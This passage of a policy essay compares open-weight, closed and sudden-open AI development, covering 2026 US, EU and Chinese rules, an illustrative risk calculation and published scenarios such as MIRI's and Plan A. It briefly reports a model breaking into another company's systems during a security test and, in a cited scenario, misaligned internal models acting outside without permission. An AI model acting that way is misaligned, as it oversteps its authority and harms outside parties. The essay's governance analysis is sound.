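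Developers can't prevent misuse through licences. Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the model anyway, according to Özcan and colleagues. Controls on the websites that host models are more promising. Tse and colleagues suggest that these sites check who their users are and monitor use. This would stop some casual misuse, but people can still re-upload altered copies without the original restrictions or share them elsewhere.

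### What governments require in late 2026

**United States.** The federal government asks more of developers of closed models than of developers of open ones. Trump's order of 2 June directs agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no compulsory licence. The test doesn't cover biology, where the case against open weights is strongest.

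The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the detailed framework that followed in August does. The White House has not published the framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it applies only to closed models and does not restrict open models once developers have released them. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were considering whether to add open-weight models. Leaving open models out is a change from 2024, when the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised the government to decide which models needed testing before anyone released their weights.

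A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai explains the exemption by saying that early testing is feasible when a company controls the weights and the release date. But the developer of an open model controls both until the day it publishes. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and Tech Policy Press argued that this was no reason to test it less rigorously. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* counters that the year's break-ins call for better containment by the developers involved, and do not show that every downloadable model needs federal review. That is a fair argument against testing every small model, but a weaker one against testing the few most capable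 models, because their release is permanent.

The government has also gone beyond voluntary requests. *Lawfare* reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Such an order would not work on models with open weights.

Chinese open-weight models are outside the framework. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," a policy adviser said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). According to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials had still not restricted Chinese AI companies' models in November, but were considering making American companies disclose that they use them. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Disclosure might reduce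 American dependence on Chinese models, but it would do nothing about misuse, because criminals wouldn't disclose which models they use.

One American arrangement covers both open and closed developers. Six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. They promised internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee to follow up on problems. EdexLive's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence* notes that none of this is legally enforceable.

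The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for both open and closed models. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, to test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

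A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is six times its number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If Heron has 100 billion parameters and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the line, so Heron gets no exemption. With half as many tokens it would fall below the line, even if it were just as good at hacking. The EU can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only after someone notices the danger.

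The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so it legally covers both Moonshot and Meta, but it is harder to enforce against a company with few assets in Europe. Article 93 lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a developer can recall only a closed one. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor. Özcan and colleagues explain that it directs developers of open models towards safeguards before release and clear warnings for users.

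**China.** China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say they mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. On 16 October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft would cover putting restricted models on computers abroad, but would not cover foreigners' use of them through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

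The exemption lets people abroad keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public. If simplified licensing still requires developers to get permission before first publishing a restricted model, Chinese officials could stop a later model's release before its weights are public. That would give them a power over China's open-weight developers that no American rule provides, though they might use it to protect China's technology rather than to keep dangerous models from the public.

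## Comparing the three routes with a worked example

Rules and compromises that make misuse less likely often make it easier for a few people to gain lasting power, and vice versa. Simple arithmetic shows how much the safest route depends on one's assumptions. The probabilities are invented to show how the parts of the argument fit together, and are not forecasts.

Let *C* be the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control, *M* the chance of one from misuse, and *P* the chance that a small group seizes lasting power. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

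1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *M*)(1 − *P*)

Each bracket is the chance of avoiding one catastrophe, so multiplying them gives the chance of avoiding all three. Pressure to cut corners on safety has no separate letter because it acts by raising the other risks, mainly *C*.

### Whether defenders keep up

In case A, defenders keep up with attackers. In case B, the technology favours attackers, which raises the risk of misuse but does not change the other two risks.

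| Route | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Misuse in case A | Total in case A | Misuse in case B | Total in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental open | 2% | 1% | 2% | 4.9% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Sudden open | 6% | 2% | 5% | 12.5% | 25% | 30.9% |
| Closed | 3% | 5% | 1% | 8.8% | 4% | 11.5% |

In case A, for example, the chance of avoiding all three risks on the incremental open route is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.951, so the total risk is 4.9%.

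In this example, the incremental open route has the lowest chance of loss of control because we assume that outside scrutiny reduces the risk slightly more than close competition increases it. Anyone more worried about racing would set that chance higher. The sudden open route has the highest chance because careless developers can copy a system that nobody has had time to study. The closed route keeps dangerous systems away from most criminals but leaves a few people in control of those systems.

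The incremental open route is safest in case A. In case B, misuse rises by 13 percentage points on that route and by only three on the closed route, so the closed route becomes the safest. The two routes swap ranks even though developers are no more careful or less power-hungry than in case A.

A developer has to decide without knowing which case it is in. With these numbers, the closed route has the lower average risk if the chance of case B is above about 39%. The answer may differ between fields. In the personal essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an OpenAI researcher argues that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in computer security. Once writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features, and even a small charity can have an AI watching its network all night. The researcher is less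 sure about biology and sees refusals there as a way to gain time. But a developer that publishes a model's weights usually releases its skills in both fields, so the same release could belong to case A for computer security and case B for biology.

### If the secret gets out

The closed route's 11.5% in case B holds only if the weights stay secret. If they leak, criminals have a dangerous system that nobody outside the company has prepared for, so the risk of misuse rises to 25%, the same as on the sudden open route. The closed route's total risk becomes 1 − (0.97 × 0.75 × 0.95), or 30.9%, far higher than the incremental open route's 17.5%.

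If *q* is the chance of such a leak, the average risk on the closed route is:

11.5% × (1 − *q*) + 30.9% × *q*

This equals 17.5% when *q* is about 31%, so the closed route is safer in case B only if the chance of a leak is below that. In case A, it is riskier than the incremental open route even with perfect secrecy.

The 31% applies only to leaks that surprise defenders. If the leak comes after defenders are as ready as they would be on the incremental open route, misuse rises to 15% rather than 25%, the closed route's total is 21.7%, and the break-even chance of a leak is about 59%. So a closed developer that can do nothing more to prevent theft can still make its route safer by equipping defenders early, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview.

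The limit also applies to all developers together. If six companies hold equally dangerous systems, each has to keep its chance of a leak to about 6%, because the chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.94⁶, or about 31%. A seventh company that publishes similar weights does the same damage as a thief. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the closed ones, so secrecy is probably more likely to fail through publication than through theft.

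### How the ranking moves

Developers can't simply choose whether the next idea will bring a small step or a jump, so a developer that publishes its methods hoping for the incremental open route may get the sudden one. In case A, openness is riskier on average than the closed route if the chance of a jump is above about 51%. The true threshold is probably higher, because a jump would also make closed development more dangerous by leaving the company with more power and less experience of its own system.

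It may be possible to make a jump less likely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that gradual takeoff is safer than sudden takeoff, and that it is more likely if AGI arrives soon. The second claim would be explained by a hardware overhang, because if chips pile up for another 20 years before somebody finds the missing method, that method will have far more computing power to run on. A company that wants to build AGI quickly has an interest in believing this argument, and an earlier arrival leaves less time to learn how to control the system. The post responds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it.

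The effect of difficult control is harder to predict. In case A, the closed route becomes less risky than the incremental open one if its chance of loss of control is about three percentage points lower. A reduction that large may not be possible when control is easy, but when control is hard, a closed developer could achieve a much larger one by using a long lead for safety work. But if secrecy makes loss of control more likely, as Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues, difficult control is a reason for more scrutiny instead.

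In the next table, each row changes the assumptions it names and otherwise keeps to case A.

| Assumption | Order, safest first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Incremental open, closed | People can learn from each release, and no jump occurs |
| Fast takeoff | Closed, sudden open | There are no small steps to learn from |
| Control is easy | Incremental open, closed, sudden open | The main worry is who holds power |
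| Control is hard, and time is what developers lack | Closed, incremental open, sudden open | A longer lead allows more safety work |
| Control is hard, and outside criticism is what they lack | Incremental open, closed, sudden open | More people look for flaws |
| Attackers are favoured and secrecy is strong | Closed, incremental open, sudden open | Few attackers get the system |
| Attackers are favoured and secrecy is weak | Incremental open, then closed and sudden open about equal | A leak gives attackers the system by surprise |

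### Can the sudden open route come first?

With the figures used so far, this route is worse than the incremental open route on all three risks, so it carries more risk overall however the risks are weighted.

A sudden advance by one group, followed by open publication, could carry the least risk under different assumptions. Suppose gradual open development would produce a race so close that everyone neglects safety, while a closed developer would be strongly tempted to seize power. One careful group then makes a sudden advance by adding a last idea to the published research. It keeps that idea secret until it has finished its safety work and helped defenders prepare, and then publishes everything.

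| Route | Loss of control | Misuse | Seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental open | 10% | 2% | 1% | 12.7% |
| Sudden open, careful group | 4% | 2% | 3% | 8.7% |
| Closed | 3% | 1% | 15% | 18.4% |

This depends heavily on luck, because nobody can arrange for the careful group to have the idea first. If a careless group would have a 40% chance of losing control, its total risk would be 43%. The sudden open route would then have a lower average risk than the incremental one only if the careful group won at least 88% of the time. The careful group would also need to finish before its rivals, who are missing only that one idea, found it themselves. These conditions could be met, but relying on them would be a poor plan.

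### What the formula leaves out

The three risks affect one another, but assuming they are independent does not change the order of the incremental open and closed routes in case B. If the three catastrophes never happened together, the total risk would be the sum of the three risks, 18% on the incremental open route and 12% on the closed one. If they overlapped as much as possible, the total would be the largest of the three, 15% on the incremental open route and 5% on the closed one.

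It matters more when one risk changes another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that spreading AI systems that can do AI research also makes loss of control more likely, because more organisations can then work at the frontier and it becomes harder to get all of them to pause. If this raised the chance of loss of control on the incremental open route from 2% to 6% in case B, that route's total risk would be 20.9%. The closed route would then carry less risk as long as the chance of a leak was below 48%, instead of 31%.

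**Some catastrophes are worse than others.** The formula counts a pandemic that kills ten million people as one catastrophe and human extinction as one catastrophe. To correct this, suppose extinction from loss of control counts as 1, lasting rule by a small group as 0.5, and a typical misuse catastrophe, from which the world would recover, as 0.1. Adding up each risk multiplied by its weight gives these scores for case B:

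- Incremental open: 2 + (15 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.5) = 4.0
- Closed: 3 + (4 × 0.1) + (5 × 0.5) = 5.9
- Sudden open: 6 + (25 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.5) = 9.5

The incremental open route is now the safest again, even though attackers have the advantage. The closed route is safer only if a misuse catastrophe is at least 27% as bad as extinction. That threshold falls to 9% for somebody who has no objection to rule by a small group. Alexander came close to that view on Slate Star Codex in 2015, so he could favour secrecy even if he thought misuse was much less bad than extinction.

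These weights are partly moral judgements, and better evidence about AI won't settle them. Forethought's researchers lean against a single Western project because it would concentrate power, but they admit they haven't modelled how this danger compares with AI takeover or the spread of world-ending weapons.

**Some disasters fit none of the three letters.** Barnett and Scher list war between great powers as a separate risk, and secret development could raise it by making each side afraid of what the other has. The OpenAI researcher thinks that if things go badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess" of smaller failures. In the essay's example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China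 stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

No AI takes over in this story, although misaligned internal models once or twice act in the outside world without permission. The terrorist attack is too small to count towards *M*. The closed route appears halfway through, as a reaction to misuse, and helps cause the war. A government that compares the routes only at the beginning would miss this.

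The formula compares a world that follows one route with a world that follows another, but a company decides only what to do with its own work. If it closes its model while four rivals publish theirs, it barely reduces misuse. Closing may still help in another way, if the company's research is good enough that publishing it would speed up everyone else. Each company should therefore ask how much its own decision would change the three risks, given what the others are likely to do. The effect may be large for the leader and almost nothing for the tenth-best developer.

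### How published analyses rank the options

Published rankings mostly compare government strategies, so their options only partly match the three routes. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about powerful AI for decades. They rate four scenarios by judgement, without calculating probabilities.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
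|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world builds an "off switch" for AI and then halts dangerous development | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| The American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

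Of these, the American project is closest to the closed route. Private development with little regulation is closest to the present mixture of open and closed companies, and Barnett and Scher expect it to lead to the open release of very capable models. In their ratings, as in case B, closing development lowers the risk of misuse and raises the risk of lasting regimes.

Unlike the worked example, they rate loss of control high in both scenarios, which makes the choice between open and closed much less important. If the chance of losing control in case B were 50% on either route, the totals would be 57.9% for the incremental open route and 54.4% for the closed one. Halving that chance would help far more than switching routes, lowering the closed total to 31.6%. This helps explain why people with this view put most of their effort into stopping or slowing development.

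Experts disagree enormously about that one input. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, list published estimates of the chance of extinction from AI that run from 0%, from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky. They sort expert opinion into three groups:

- The *dominance doctrine* expects superintelligence soon and expects its owners to control it, so whoever builds it first could overpower everyone else.
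- The *extinction doctrine* expects much the same pace but thinks humans will lose control.
- The *replacement doctrine* expects AI to take over many jobs without changing the basic rules of economics or world politics.

Someone who accepts the dominance doctrine has a strong reason to keep methods secret and try to win. Someone who accepts the extinction doctrine gains little from winning and has reason to want a halt. To someone who accepts the replacement doctrine, openness looks fairly safe and spreads the benefits. The dominance and extinction doctrines include the same view of speed, so evidence about control could settle the argument between them, but evidence of faster progress can't.

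The OpenAI researcher rejects both complete control and complete distribution, and recommends restrictions aimed at specific, measurable dangers, with continued public access to the best models. The essay's strongest argument is that a company that trusts a system enough to let it train its successor or work on national security should also be able to build good enough safeguards to offer it to the public. But this argument supports selling monitored access more than publishing weights, and the researcher works for a company that sells access.

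### Plan A: open research, closed weights

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommended a combination that fits none of the three routes. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040. The central idea, as explained in *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a researcher at METR, is that anyone can see whatever an AI company's researchers can see, such as training code or network design, and run any experiment those researchers can run. The weights remain inaccessible, even to the companies' own researchers.

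Alexander helped write some of the plan, despite his warnings in 2015 about publishing AI research. Control over chips makes the difference. Dr. Amoral could still download the plans for an AI, but he would have no supercomputer to run it on. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If one of them secretly used the remaining 1.5%, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

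Plan A is meant to lower all three risks together. Locked weights limit misuse, shared research lets other companies and countries catch up, and the delay gives researchers time to work on control. The delay also creates a hardware overhang, because the world keeps building chips. If the agreement collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore calls for destroying all data centres built since the agreement began if it fails. It is hard to imagine either government doing this willingly when it trusts the other least.

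Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry out his plan, and thinks every alternative is worse, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. That estimate is higher than the closed route's total in case B, so by his standards the invented figures are too optimistic. The plan gives a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt it or something like it.

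The METR researcher thinks total transparency would make dangerous practices much easier to find. Evaluators now have to justify each question to a company in advance. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. But with total transparency, companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

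One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* objects that open research could uncover a method so efficient that superhuman AI would run on modest hardware. Controlling data centres would then achieve little. The critic would instead let only vetted researchers share advanced ideas, with criminal penalties for leaks. Another commenter asks how that would save the agreement, since both governments would know the method and either could use it in secret. One of the plan's authors sees some benefit in restricting research but worries that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The author also concedes that Plan S, a much longer shutdown, might be better than Plan A.

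Much of this dispute is about whether better methods will keep needing large amounts of computing power. One commenter guesses that about 90% of the progress in methods depends on that computing power. If that continues, governments can allow open research as long as they control the chips. But if a single idea could remove the need for a data centre, publishing it would put the world on the sudden open route, whatever the agreement said about weights.
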